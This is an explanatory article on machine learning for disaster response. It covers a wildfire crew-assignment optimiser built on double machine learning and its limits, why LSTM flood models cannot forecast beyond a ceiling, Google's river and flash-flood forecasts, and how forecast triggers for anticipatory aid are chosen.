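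The optimiser moves hotshot crews of about 20 people, but the reports list many kinds of staff, so the team also had to decide what counts as a crew. When a fire gained one hotshot crew, its total staffing rose by 63 people on average, so the team counted every 63 people on a fire as one crew. In the optimiser, a crew of 20 therefore has the effect of 63 people. That is reasonable if the other 43 follow the crew to its next fire, which they may not do in a severe shortage.

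The team trained its models on 2015–2022 and tested them on 2023 and 2024, as an agency would have to.

### Why more crews go with more growth

Dispatchers send the most crews to the worst fires. Suppose that every crew really does reduce a fire's growth by 50 acres a day, and that the records contain four days:

| Day | Weather | Crews | Growth (acres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm | 1 | 250 |
| 2 | Calm | 3 | 150 |
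| 3 | Windy | 7 | 1,150 |
| 4 | Windy | 9 | 1,050 |

A straight line through these four points rises by 130 acres for each extra crew. The line summarizes the records accurately but is a poor guide for assigning crews, because a rule built on it would send none. Wind causes both the fire growth and the deployment of crews, and this confounding makes the crews look harmful.

Boussioux and colleagues found the same pattern in the real records. Ordinary regression associated more crews with more growth. A more flexible machine-learning model, given the same data in one step, also associated more crews with larger fires over some ranges.

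### Double machine learning

Double machine learning removes the part of the pattern that the recorded conditions explain. It works in four steps:

1. Train a model to predict a fire's growth from the conditions alone, leaving out the crews.
2. Train another model to predict how many crews dispatchers usually send in those conditions.
3. Subtract both predictions from what happened, which leaves the unexpected growth and the unexpected crews.
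4. Train a last model to predict the unexpected growth from the unexpected crews.

If *Y* is growth, *T* is the number of crews and *X* is the set of conditions, then

ΔY = Y − g(X)  and  ΔT = T − m(X)

where *g* is the growth model and *m* is the crew model. The last model, *f*, estimates ΔY from ΔT and *X*. The predicted growth with any number of crews *x* is then

g(X) + f(x − m(X), X)

On calm days in the four-day example, dispatchers send an average of two crews and the fire grows by an average of 200 acres. On windy days the averages are eight crews and 1,100 acres. Day 1 had one crew fewer than average for its weather and 50 acres more growth, while day 2 had one crew more and 50 acres less. Days 3 and 4 follow the same pattern, so each extra crew goes with 50 acres less growth, which is the true effect. For a windy day with ten crews, the formula predicts 1,100 − 2 × 50 = 1,000 acres.

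The team also used cross-fitting, splitting the fires into three groups and predicting each group's growth and crews with models trained on the other two. Without this, a model could memorise a fire and leave almost no unexplained variation for the last step to use.

The method cannot correct for factors missing from the data. Suppose the commander on day 4 ordered nine crews because she expected a wind change that was not in the weather data, and the change added 300 acres. Growth on day 4 becomes 1,350 acres, and the same four steps now give the result that each crew *adds* 25 acres. The team included as many conditions as it could, with advice from the Forest Service, but says that some bias may remain.

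It also added a constraint that forbids the last model from predicting more growth when more crews are present. This is sensible, since few people would expect extra crews to make a fire grow. But it means the paper's smooth downward curve is partly an assumption, and readers should not take its direction as a finding.

The constraint doesn't set the size of the effect, which is also uncertain. In the version of the model with the most inputs, 38% of fires had a flat curve, so crews made no difference to the prediction. The team treats these flat curves as a software failure. It built four versions of the model and, for each fire, averaged only the versions in which crews had an effect. If crews make little difference to some fires, this procedure overstates their effect on those fires.

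### How well the model predicts growth

On the test years, the growth model explained about 30% of the variation in next-day growth (an R-squared of 0.295). The full model's average error was 368 acres, more than the median fire grew in a day.

Much of that modest skill comes from the previous day's data. The R-squared was 0.20 with only the fire reports, excluding the fire's most recent growth. Adding recent growth raised it to 0.27, and adding all the weather, fuel, terrain and satellite data raised it only to 0.295. A model that relies so heavily on the previous day's data will be late to predict when a quiet fire suddenly starts spreading fast.

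The full model adds crew numbers to the first step but predicts no better. Its R-squared was 0.286, slightly lower than without them. Crews may still be useful even though the numbers don't improve predictions. Conditions alone explain about 65% of the variation in crew numbers, which leaves the model little independent variation to learn from, and the growth model already includes the effect of a normal deployment. But the optimiser depends on the difference between sending a crew and not sending it, and good scores on the test years would not show that the model estimates this difference correctly.

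### From predictions to crew itineraries

The optimiser plans 14 days at a time. Two numbers, the area burned and the latest day's growth, describe each fire's current state. The model predicts the next day's state with no crews, one crew, two crews and so on, then does the same from each predicted state. Each path through this branching diagram is a plan for the fire, such as three crews for four days and then none, and ends in a predicted number of burned acres.

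A second diagram tracks each crew's location, the day and whether the crew has had its rest, so a path through it is an itinerary. In the experiments, crews travelled at realistic road speeds and had to take three days off by a set deadline. The optimiser picks one plan for each fire and one itinerary for each crew to minimise the total acres burned by the end of the fortnight. No plan may use more crews at a fire on any day than the itineraries place there.

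There are far too many possible combinations to list, so the solver starts with a few and assigns a value to each crew-day at each fire. It then searches for fire plans whose benefit exceeds the value of the crew-days they use, and for itineraries with the highest value. It adds these and updates the values until no new plan or itinerary improves the total. Combined with other standard techniques, this search came within 1.2% of the best possible total in every test on the real fire data, on a laptop.

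In Northern California in early July 2024, for example, the optimiser had 21 crews to assign to seven fires. It assigned crews to attack two of them early, left others with few or none, and moved crews to the Grande fire on the eighth day.

### Acres saved, according to the model

The team compared the optimiser with four simple rules, using all the recorded fires in June, July and August of 2023 and 2024. The table shows the acres saved compared with sending no crews, when each region uses only its own crews:

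| Rule | 2023 | Share | 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign crews at random | 42,569 | 1.24% | 52,709 | 0.59% |
| Largest fires first | 51,894 | 1.51% | 55,011 | 0.62% |
| Closest fires first | 64,572 | 1.88% | 87,486 | 0.98% |
| Biggest predicted saving tomorrow | 71,620 | 2.09% | 98,515 | 1.11% |
| Optimiser | 148,185 | 4.31% | 183,924 | 2.07% |

The optimiser saved about twice as many acres as the best simple rule and about three times as many as sending crews to the largest fires. The largest-fires rule is the closest to past practice, because a fire's size was the main predictor of how many crews it received. But the team did not compare the optimiser with dispatchers' actual assignments. When the optimiser could also move crews between regions, as NMAC does by committee, it saved another 47,982 acres over the two summers, or 14% more.

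The acres saved are a better guide than the percentages, which look too small because the total includes acres that burned before the two weeks began. For the second half of August 2024, the table for Northern California lists three fires and a total of 463,495 acres without crews. A model trained on days when a fire grew by less than 4,000 acres will rarely predict more growth than that, so three fires could add at most about 168,000 acres in 14 days, and most of the total must have burned earlier.

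The acres saved are predictions, and the team did not observe any fire that burned less because of the optimiser. The team used the same learned model to choose the assignments and to score them, so the optimiser was bound to do at least as well as the simple rules. It did so in all 94 regional tests, which the team treats as a check on the software.

Using the same model to choose and evaluate an assignment also inflates its estimated benefit. Suppose a crew would save exactly 100 acres at any of ten fires, but the model's estimates range from 50 to 150. The optimiser sends the crew to the fire with the highest estimate, so the estimated saving is 150 acres when the true saving is 100.

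The optimiser was also given every fire's ignition date and the conditions for the whole fortnight in advance, which no dispatcher has, while the simple rules worked day by day. Part of its lead may therefore come from foresight. The team calls this a best-case evaluation and would, in practice, rerun the optimiser whenever new information arrived. A fair test would give the optimiser only the forecasts available each morning and score the results with a different fire model.

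The other limit is the objective, which uses acres burned as a proxy for damage because a single number keeps the calculation manageable. Yet the paper opens with a 2021 letter in which the chief of the Forest Service gave priority to "fires that threaten communities and infrastructure". The method can take other objectives, but the published experiments count only acres. They also leave out crew costs and any benefits of a fire, which the cost-plus-net-value-change measure would include.

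### The fastest days are missing

The team set the 4,000-acre limit, which removed the top 15% of fire-days by growth, to exclude reporting errors and focus on the fires that drive most daily dispatch decisions. They say the result is not "a model of tail fire behavior".

Those days matter a great deal to anyone who cares about houses or lives. Balch, Iglesias and colleagues, in *The fastest-growing and most destructive fires in the US (2001 to 2020)*, a 2024 study, used satellite data to measure the daily growth of 60,012 American fires. They looked for the growth rate that best separated destructive fires from the rest and found it at 1,620 hectares in a day, which is 4,003 acres. Fires that passed this rate on at least one day were only 2.7% of the total, but they caused:

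- 78% of the structures destroyed (80,700 buildings)
- 66% of the deaths (337 people)
- 61% of the money spent on suppression ($18.9 billion)

The two thresholds match by coincidence. One is a percentile of a filtered set of reports, and the other comes from a search for the rate that best predicts destruction. The filter removes single days, while Balch and colleagues count whole fires, so the slower days of a very destructive fire can still be in the training data. The data has no example of the day that made such a fire exceptional, but it would be wrong to say that the model ignores 78% of the destruction. The test set went through the same filter, so the R-squared of about 0.3 doesn't measure how well the model predicts those exceptional days.

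How much this matters for assigning crews depends on whether crews can slow or prevent fast fires. Balch and colleagues write that fast fires often overwhelm firefighters, who have to switch from protecting homes to evacuating people. If a crew can't slow a fire on its worst day, leaving that day out will not change where the crew saves the most acres. But a crew that arrives earlier might prevent the worst day.

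Suppose fire A grows by 1,000 acres a day, or 800 with a crew. Fire B usually grows by 500 acres, or 400 with a crew, but has a 10% chance of running for 20,000 acres. A model trained on records that exclude such runs predicts that a crew would save 200 acres at A and 100 at B, so the crew goes to A. But if early work at B would cut the chance of a run from 10% to 8%, expected growth there would fall from 2,450 acres to 1,968, a saving of 482 acres, and the crew should go to B. If the crew can't change the chance of a run, A is the right choice. The filtered records can't be used to determine which is true, because they contain no runs.

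Boussioux himself told Falconer that the hard thing is "to predict which fire is going to blow up". An agency could add a separate model to predict blow-ups and use the optimiser on ordinary days, though someone would have to decide each morning which model to use.

Fires are also growing faster. Balch and colleagues estimate that the average peak daily growth of fires in the western United States in 2020 was 249% of its 2001 level, or about two and a half times as high. (Their abstract gives this as "+249%", but the text explains that it is a ratio, not an increase.) The rise is only about 40 hectares a day, so it describes the typical western fire more than the extreme ones. Still, if typical growth keeps rising, growth will exceed 4,000 acres on more days, and a team that retrained with the same cut-off would discard more of the change each year.

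### Fires that never reach the records

Crews put out most fires in the first few hours, long before anyone files a detailed report. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, point out that data on suppression exist mostly for larger fires. They use the term "suppression bias" for the effect of removing mild fires, which leaves mostly those that burned in extreme weather.

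For example, suppose 100 fires start in a season, 80 in mild weather and 20 in severe weather. Crews catch 78 of the mild-weather fires and 12 of the severe-weather ones. The large-fire records then contain only the ten fires that crews failed to stop, eight of them in severe weather. A model trained on those records has no examples of the 90 fires that crews caught.

If the climate changes so that 30 of the 100 fires start in severe weather, and crews succeed at the same rates as before in each type of weather, about 14 fires escape instead of ten. Recorded escapes rise by nearly 40%, even though the number of ignitions has not changed and the crews are no less effective.

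Kreider and colleagues studied this effect by simulation, because there are almost no landscapes where people leave all fires alone. They simulated 1,000 ignitions at 25 levels of dryness, with and without suppression, and repeated this 40 times. As the fuel dried, the burned area grew by 5.0% a year under maximum suppression and by 1.8% a year with none. Suppression still reduced the total area burned, because the area started from a lower base.

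Under maximum suppression, the largest 1% of simulated fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, close to the 98% in long-term American records. That agreement makes the mechanism plausible but does not confirm the growth rates, since each simulated fire burned over uniform fuel on a constant slope. The simulation also assumed that crews never run short. In a season like 2026, more mild fires would escape because no crew was free to attack them, and they would enter the records as large fires. A model trained on earlier seasons would then be applied to fires that are easier to stop than those in its training data.

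An optimiser that minimises acres burned could make the bias worse, because it favours the fires where a crew saves the most acres. These will often be fires in moderate weather that crews can stop. In the simulations, maximum suppression more than doubled the proportion of each fire that burned at high severity. The paper recommends allowing more low-intensity fires to burn where it is safe, since these clear fuel and do less damage. A 14-day plan does not count the benefit of having less fuel next summer.

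### Burned forest changes the link between weather and fire

A model trained on the past twenty years has learned how much forest burns in given weather with a given amount of fuel. Fire suppression and fire itself change the amount of fuel.

*The Western United States Large Forest-Fire Stochastic Simulator (WULFFSS) 1.0*, by Williams, Hansen and colleagues, reviews evidence that fire suppression and past fires both affect how much forest burns. In dry western forests that used to burn every 5 to 30 years, a century of putting out fires has let fuel build up, so dry weather now leads to more burning than it once did. By contrast, an analysis of more than 1,000 western forest fires found that a burned area limits the spread of later fires for 5 to 20 years.

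The same hot week can produce a large fire in a forest that has not burned for a century and a small one in a forest that burned five years ago. This is a relationship shift if the model has no data on fuel, but an input shift if it has up-to-date fuel maps. The input shift is easier to handle, as long as the training data include some recently burned forest. Boussioux and colleagues give their model 18 measures of fuel, so it can adjust if somebody updates the maps after every season.

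Overall, the loss of fuel to earlier fires probably offsets only part of the growth in burned area. The annual area of western forest burned grew tenfold between 1985 and 2024. Williams and colleagues cite a simulation of parts of the Sierra Nevada in which the loss of fuel reduced projected increases by only 10–15%. In another simulation, which treated the whole western forest as a single unit, even a very strong fuel effect only halved the rate of increase up to 2050. An agency should therefore not expect the forest to run out of fuel soon. But crews are assigned to particular fires, and the effect could decide whether a fire heading into a recent burn scar gets a crew.

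WULFFSS is designed to run inside a model of forest growth, so that each simulated fire reduces the fuel available to the next. It reproduced 83% of the year-to-year variation in burned forest area over its training period. Its monthly steps and 12-kilometre grid squares are too coarse for directing crews, but it can help plan budgets and fuel clearing.

### What agencies use in 2026

American agencies use AI mainly to find fires and sort information about them. Falconer reported that cameras, satellite systems and weather tools help western states detect fires and send crews sooner. Fallon, of the U.S. Wildland Fire Service, said AI helps analysts separate "noise from reality" in satellite data. California's state fire agency uses it to track buildings, cleared space around homes and evacuation routes across 31 million acres, according to FireRescue1's *CAL FIRE turns to AI mapping to sharpen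 wildfire planning* (2026). A map like that could help an optimiser's objective count houses and people instead of acres. Using models to assign crews is still at the research stage. GAO has also warned that a lack of data on rare events limits AI's ability to forecast extreme fires.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Trustworthy Data-Driven Wildfire Risk Prediction and Understanding in Western Canada* that indices calculated from the weather, such as the Canadian Fire Weather Index, are still the most widely adopted tools for rating daily fire danger. They write that these indices are easy to use but flag overly broad areas, and often underestimate how severe a fire will be because they lack detailed fuel data. Their own model predicts where fires are likely the next day. On the 2023 and 2024 seasons it scored 0.90 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and runs from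 0 to 1. That score depends on how many places and days without fires the test includes, so an agency cannot use it alone to estimate how many false alarms to expect across a whole province.

Canada's forest service is also replacing a slower planning tool, the simulator BurnP3+, which maps how likely each area is to burn and how intense a fire there would be. According to *Mila, federal researchers develop AI tool to better predict wildfire behaviour* (McLauchlan, 2026), the service worked with the Montréal institute Mila to build an AI model that imitates the simulator and runs 800 to 3,400 times faster. That reduces the work from months to hours, so planners could redo the maps as the climate and vegetation change. But the AI model learned from the simulator's output, so it will reproduce any mistakes the simulator makes about a hotter climate.

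Mila has also worked on fires that are already burning. *DailyWildfireCAN* (Ettahri, Abdelwahed and colleagues, 2026) assembled records of 2,440 Canadian fires from 2017 to 2024 and trained models to predict which 90-metre squares will burn the next day. The data include 2023, when about 15 million hectares burned, more than twice the previous record, so researchers can train or test on an extreme season. Mila said in a November 2026 release on WebWire, *Using AI to predict where wildfires will spread tomorrow*, that nobody had yet validated these models in the field for emergency use. Their accuracy varied considerably with the size of the fire and the region. The inputs cover weather, terrain, vegetation and human influence on the land, but not how many crews were on each fire. The models could therefore show a dispatcher where a fire is heading, but not how much a crew would slow it.

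## Floods: forecasting beyond the record and acting on the forecast

River gauge records, unlike fire records, don't depend on how emergency services respond, so apart from the effect of dams and diversions, they show what a storm does on its own. But the worst floods are rare, and most gauges have recorded few or none of them. A model has to estimate them from smaller floods, and a warming climate brings rain heavier than any in the model's training data.

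### How a neural network turns rain into river flow

Traditional hydrological models simulate water moving through a few simple stores, such as snow, soil and groundwater, that drain towards the river. The main AI alternative is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes the weather one day at a time, often for the past year, and updates a list of numbers, called cell states, that serve as its memory. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning, but during training they can come to track slow processes such as the build-up of snow.

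Each cell has three gates, which take values between 0 and 1. The forget gate *f* sets how much of yesterday's memory to keep, the input gate *i* sets how much new information to add, and the output gate *o* sets how much of the memory to use today. The network calculates the gates, and a candidate value *g* between −1 and 1, from the day's weather and its own previous output. Then

c = f × (yesterday's c) + i × g

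h = o × tanh(c)

flow = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

where *c* is the cell state, tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range −1 to 1, and *b* and the *w*s are constants fixed in training. Hydrologists often give flow in millimetres a day, which is the depth of water if it were spread over the whole catchment.

Suppose a cell has a state of 0.5 after a damp week, and on a rainy day *f* is 0.9, *i* is 0.8 and *g* is 0.9. The new state is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.17, and its tanh is 0.82. If the output gate is fully open and the cell's weight is 80 mm, the cell adds 66 mm to the flow. Because *i* and *g* cannot exceed 1, a storm ten times as heavy could raise the state to at most 1.45 with the same forget gate, and the cell would add at most 72 mm, which is 6 mm more.

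### Why the forecast levels off

Every *h* lies between −1 and 1, so the predicted flow can never exceed *b* plus the sum of the weights' absolute values. In *Unveiling the Limits of Deep Learning Models in Hydrological Extrapolation Tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) calculated this ceiling for networks of 64 cells trained on 196 Swiss catchments, and found that it averaged 73 mm a day. The largest flow in the training data was 183 mm a day, during a flood in August 2005, and flows on 66 training days were above the ceiling. The networks could not reproduce those flows, even though they had processed each of those days 20 times.

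The team then replaced the rain on 201 very wet days with design storms, the estimates of extreme rain that engineers use to size drains and dams. The highest resulting flow was 60 mm, after 304 mm of rain in a day. Even 1,000 mm a day for several days did not raise the flow further. Switzerland's record for a whole year is 4,173 mm.

Earlier studies had attributed the problem to full memory cells, whose tanh is so close to 1 that more rain hardly changes it. Baste and colleagues counted a cell as full when the absolute value of its tanh reached 0.9. One-day storms filled at most about 50–75% of the cells, and heavier rain barely changed that share. The gates also contributed, because in most one-day design storms either the input gate kept the rain out of the memory or the forget gate discarded most of what the memory held.

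A gate can shut out heavy rain because its value depends on a weighted sum that includes the rain. Suppose training has produced an input gate of

i = 1 / (1 + e^−(2 − 0.03 × rain))

The gate is 0.62 on a day with 50 mm of rain, so the cell takes in most of the new information, but at 300 mm the gate falls to 0.0009 and the cell takes in almost nothing. Training does little to correct this because hardly any training days are that wet.

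Full cells matter more in longer storms. In the 66 mm example, a second day of extreme rain would raise the cell state from 1.45 to 2.31, and a third would raise it to 3.07, where its tanh is 0.996, close to the limit of 1. At one Swiss gauge, up to 32 of the 64 cells filled in a one-day storm and up to 52 in a three-day storm.

At the three gauges with the strongest response, the 300-year storm brought 39% more rain than the 50-year storm, but the LSTM predicted only 6% more flow. The predicted share of rain reaching the river therefore fell by about a quarter. Hydrologists expect that share to rise or at least hold steady, because soaked ground absorbs less.

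Baste and colleagues could not establish why training leaves the ceiling so low. Training minimises the average squared error, and the 66 days were about 0.01% of the data, so fitting them better may lower that average by less than a small loss of accuracy on ordinary days would raise it. Their experiment is also limited because it changed the rain but not the temperature or sunshine, and applied rain measured at one station to a whole catchment. Nobody has observed the floods these storms would cause, so the experiment can show that a predicted response is implausible but can't measure its error.

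### What the 50% shortfall measures

In *Beyond Observed Extremes*, Guan, Shan and colleagues (2025) measured model errors on real floods. For each of 416 catchments in Central Europe, they removed from the training data every year with a flood above the ten-year level, which withheld about three floods per catchment. They call these floods unprecedented, though many were unprecedented only relative to the training data. They then tested three traditional models, an LSTM and three hybrids of the two on the withheld floods.

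The reported underestimation of over 50% is the typical shortfall in the predicted flood peak, not the share of floods the models missed. If a river peaked at 100 cubic metres a second, the LSTM typically predicted about 40.

| Model | Shortfall, ordinary annual floods | Shortfall, unprecedented floods |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional (HBV) | 51% | 66% |
| Traditional (SIMHYD) | 53% | 69% |
| Traditional (GR4J) | 41% | 54% |
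| LSTM | 43% | 60% |
| Three hybrids | 36–37% | 55–56% |

These figures are medians across catchments. The LSTM fell 43% short on ordinary floods, so unfamiliarity explains only part of the 60% shortfall on unprecedented ones. Other kinds of models have the problem too. The best model on unprecedented floods was GR4J, a traditional model with four parameters.

Guan and colleagues also trained each model on one catchment at a time. Hydrologists usually get better results by training one LSTM on hundreds of catchments, because a flood that is unprecedented on one river may resemble a past flood on another. The 60% is therefore probably too pessimistic for a model trained that way, though this approach would help less with a storm that set records across a whole region.

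### How far the remedies help

Baste and colleagues tried larger networks, more catchments and a hybrid with a physical model:

| Model | Training catchments | Ceiling (mm/day) | Highest flow reached | Largest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 64 cells | Swiss | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| LSTM, 256 cells | Swiss | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| LSTM, 64 cells | Swiss and American | 115 | 84 | 299 |
| LSTM, 256 cells | Swiss and American | 193 | 110 | 299 |
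| Hybrid | Swiss | none | 144 | 183 |

Giving the LSTM four times as many cells and adding 531 American catchments to its training data nearly doubled the highest flow it could predict, but that was still well below the largest Swiss flood in the data. Giving more weight to high flows in training also improved its predictions of peak flows, but other researchers found that this made the overall forecast worse.

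In the hybrid, an LSTM sets the parameters of a traditional model every day, and the traditional model calculates the flow. The traditional model's stores release water in proportion to what they hold, so doubling the water roughly doubles the flow. For the three strongest responses, the hybrid's flow rose by 51% between the 50-year and 300-year storms. That is close to the 39% increase in rain and much more plausible than a 6% rise.

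Guan and colleagues gained less from their hybrids because they connected the two models in the opposite order. A traditional model calculated quantities such as soil moisture and passed them to an LSTM, which produced the final flow, so the LSTM still limited how high a flow the hybrid could predict. Their hybrids beat the traditional models on floods up to about 1.5 times the largest flow in training, but lost most of that advantage by twice that flow.

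A hybrid with a physical model at the end is the better choice for designing a levee, because the design depends on storms nobody has seen. The choice is harder for daily forecasting. The Swiss LSTM had a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.84 and the hybrid 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. The LSTM also had the smaller error on the 201 wet days as they actually happened. A service could run both and treat a large gap between them on a very wet day as a sign that the LSTM was near the highest flow it can predict.

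Another approach is to train a separate model on the peaks alone. Bertoli, Schröter and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Machine Learning Framework for Improved Short-Term Peak-Flow Forecasting*, did this for 857 Central European catchments and detected 87% of peaks with a false-alarm rate of 13%. They forecast six hours ahead using the river's latest measured flow, which is much easier than forecasting days ahead. Their peak model is a random forest, which averages outcomes from its training data and so cannot predict a peak larger than any in that data.

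### Google's river model

Google's Flood Hub uses an LSTM. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) describes the current model, version 2, which predicts each river's average daily flow up to seven days ahead. Its inputs are a year of past weather, the weather forecast and 92 fixed characteristics of the catchment, such as its slope and soil.

Version 2 takes weather data from four sources, including GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. A small network converts each source into a common format, and the model averages the results from whichever sources are available that day, so it can still run if one fails. Two LSTM layers of 512 cells each then run continuously across the past and the forecast period. Version 1 passed its memory from one network to another at the start of the forecast, which could cause a false jump in the predicted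 flow.

The team tested both versions on more than 1,200 rivers, using years held out of the training data. On rivers whose gauges had supplied training data, the new model's forecast six days ahead was statistically no worse than the old model's same-day estimate. On rivers without such data, the gain was one day. The median efficiency seven days ahead was 0.64 on the first group and 0.48 on the second. People with no gauge often have no other forecast, so the smaller gain may matter more. Google Research reports that the Czech hydrological service found the forecasts comparable in quality to its locally calibrated models.

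These scores cover all days, most of them without floods. Cohen and colleagues don't report recall or precision for floods, or the highest flow the model can predict. That limit should be higher than in the Swiss networks because the model has 512 cells and thousands of training gauges, but its cells have the same bounded outputs. GraphCast improved the timing of the forecasts but made them vary less than real rivers do, and AI weather models also have difficulty with record-breaking events. A daily average will also understate the peak of a small river that rises and falls within hours.

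#### A dispute over what counts as a hit

Flood scores do exist for version 1. In a 2024 evaluation, Google's team counted a hit if the forecast and the river each passed their own flood threshold within two days of each other. They calculated the river's threshold from measured flows and the model's threshold from the model's past output. Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, rescored the same results. They used the measured threshold for both and required the two to pass it on the same day. Their scores are for the model's estimates of current flow, before any error from forecasting ahead:

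| Flood size | Recall, Google's rule | Precision, Google's rule | Recall, Li's rule | Precision, Li's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 34% | 32% | 6% | 7% |
| 50-year | 21% | 21% | 5% | 2% |
| 100-year | 14% | 17% | 6% | 1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the system was not ready for real warnings, although it beat GloFAS, the European global forecasting system, under both rules. The same-day rule is strict for a model that works in daily averages, because a good forecast can count as both a miss and a false alarm if the river crosses its threshold just after midnight. But even under Google's own rule, the model missed two-thirds of ten-year floods.

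The right threshold depends on what the forecast is for. Suppose a model predicts every peak at 60% of its true size, and the river's true 20-year flood is 500 cubic metres a second. The model's own 20-year flood is then 300. A real flood of 600 produces a forecast of 360, which counts as a miss against the measured threshold and a hit against the model's. The model's threshold corrects the bias well enough to decide whether to send a warning. But an official deciding how many streets to evacuate also needs to know the flood's size, and a forecast of 360 would make the flood look minor. If the model also had a ceiling of 330, it would give the same forecast for floods of 550 and 900.

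### Flash floods learned from the news

Flash floods follow heavy rain within about six hours and often happen far from any gauge, so there were few records for training a global model. Google built a dataset called Groundsource from news reports. *Introducing Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026) describes how software collected articles about floods in 80 languages and translated them into English. The language model Gemini then separated reports of actual floods from warnings and policy stories, worked out dates from phrases such as "last Tuesday", and identified the places. The dataset contains 2.6 million floods since 2000 in more than 150 countries.

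In a manual check of Groundsource, 60% of the records had the right place and time, and 82% were close enough to be useful. If those shares hold across all its records, around 470,000 are too inaccurate to use. However, Groundsource included 85–100% of the severe floods that GDACS, an international disaster-alert system, recorded between 2020 and 2026.

The forecasting model is another LSTM. According to Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?*, it uses seven days of past weather and a 24-hour forecast to estimate the probability of a flash flood in each 20-by-20-kilometre square. It covers only squares with more than about 40,000 people and does not predict floods from dam or levee failures. A square that size can hold a whole city, so a forecast could justify calling in extra crews but would be too coarse for deciding which streets to send them to.

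Google mapped the model's recall and precision by country but gave no single global figure. It estimated that US National Weather Service flash-flood warnings have a recall of 22% and a precision of 44%, and it says its own model achieves similar results in many of the countries that floods affect most. To calculate the Weather Service figures, Google converted the warnings to its model's squares and 24-hour periods. This favors Google's model, which was built for those squares, over the Weather Service, whose forecasters issue warnings for smaller areas and a few hours at a time. Still, matching the American service in countries without weather radar would be a substantial gain, because many of them have no flash-flood warnings.

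#### Where reporters are scarce

*Groundsource* includes more floods where there are more reporters. Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues (2026) listed recency, population and coverage bias among its limitations when they presented it at a conference. Suppose two cities each have ten flash floods, and the news covers nine in the first and three in the second. Seven real floods in the second city then enter the training data as days without floods. For the same rain, the model tends to estimate a risk there a third as high as in the first city, so fewer warnings go out.

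The bias also lowers measured precision, and more so in the second city, where more floods go unreported. Google calculated recall on GDACS floods to capture the most damaging events, but it excluded countries with fewer than ten of these floods and says many African countries lack the data for a good estimate. The model's accuracy is therefore least certain in some of the places with the fewest alternatives to it.

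The number of recorded floods rises steeply after 2020, largely because more news is online. Because of this recency bias, researchers studying climate change can't use the rise as evidence that floods have become more common, and a model trained on the raw counts could overestimate how much the hazard has grown.

### When snowmelt floods become rain floods

A warmer climate changes the cause of floods as well as their size. In a cold catchment, winter snow stays on the ground until spring and then melts over several weeks, but in a warmer winter the same precipitation falls as rain and reaches the river within days.

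The main causes of river floods in Europe are already changing. Jiang, Bevacqua and Zscheischler (2022), in *River flooding mechanisms and their changes in Europe revealed by explainable machine learning*, analysed the largest flood of each year in more than a thousand catchments, 55,828 floods in all. They classified each flood by whether its main driver was recent rain, already wet soil or melting snow. Over about seventy years, the number of snowmelt floods fell significantly and the number driven by recent rain rose.

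For a model that takes in precipitation but not temperature, this is a relationship shift, because forty millimetres of January precipitation once left the river almost unchanged and now causes a flood. The shift would directly affect the model of Bertoli and colleagues, which uses only about the last day of rainfall and river flow. The flow data would help once the river had started to rise, but by then much of the warning time would be gone.

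In a model that takes temperature as an input, the same change is mostly an input shift. Warm, wet Januaries become more common, and the model can handle them if its training data include some. Pooling data from many catchments helps, because a valley that used to be snowy may now behave like a lower valley that has always had winter rain.

Google's river model uses daily temperatures and forecast snowfall. It also uses each catchment's average snow cover and average share of precipitation that falls as snow, which Cohen and colleagues treat as unchanging. In a valley that has lost much of its snow, these averages are out of date. The model may rely more on the daily temperatures, but a forecaster could check by updating the averages and seeing whether the forecast changes.

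Heavier rain does not always cause larger floods. Baste and colleagues cite research in which only 18–44% of extreme annual floods coincided with the heaviest precipitation, because soil moisture and stored snow also matter. An agency that accounted for climate change only by raising the rainfall in its model would miss floods caused by moderate rain on soaked ground.

### From a forecast to money and crews

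Forecasts lead people to send resources when someone has decided in advance what to do at a given level. The simplest arrangement is a warning threshold, such as a river height at which police close a road. Humanitarian agencies use the same idea to release money. Before the flood season, they agree on a trigger, a list of actions and a source of funds, and they release the money when the forecast passes the trigger. This avoids a debate in the few days when help is most useful, but it also limits how staff can respond to facts the trigger leaves out.

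In July 2020, the United Nations' emergency fund released $5.2 million in Bangladesh on the basis of flood forecasts as the Jamuna river rose. A longer-range forecast put the agencies on standby, and a second, up to five days ahead, triggered the aid. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021) found in *Anticipatory cash transfers in climate disaster response* that households that received cash were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that did not.

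Agencies set triggers at different levels. Li and colleagues note that Zambia's plan uses a 20-year flood. A trigger at that level pays out rarely and so needs a smaller fund, but it depends on accurate forecasts of large floods, which models predict least well.

#### A worked trigger

Suppose a fund covers 20 districts for ten flood seasons, which makes 200 district-seasons. A payout costs $1 million and prevents $3 million of harm if a flood follows. The forecasts are accurate in the sense that floods follow 50% of the forecasts of 50%, and so on:

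| Forecast chance of flood | District-seasons | Floods |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 8 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 25% | 40 | 10 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 2.5% | 80 | 2 |

The fund has to choose the lowest forecast at which it will pay:

| Trigger | Payouts | Floods caught | Floods missed | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 27 | 2 | $14m |
| 50% | 30 | 18 | 17 | 12 | $24m |
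| 25% | 70 | 28 | 7 | 42 | $14m |
| 10% | 120 | 33 | 2 | 87 | −$21m |

Lowering the trigger from 50% to 25% catches ten more floods and adds 30 false alarms. Recall rises from 51% to 80%, and precision falls from 60% to 40%. The extra payouts cost $40 million and prevent $30 million of harm, so the fund should keep the trigger at 50%.

In general, paying is worthwhile when the probability of a flood times the harm prevented exceeds the cost, so the trigger should be at

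p = cost / harm prevented

which is one-third here. If early help prevented $5 million of harm, the right trigger would be 20%, and the fund should pay at the 25% forecasts too.

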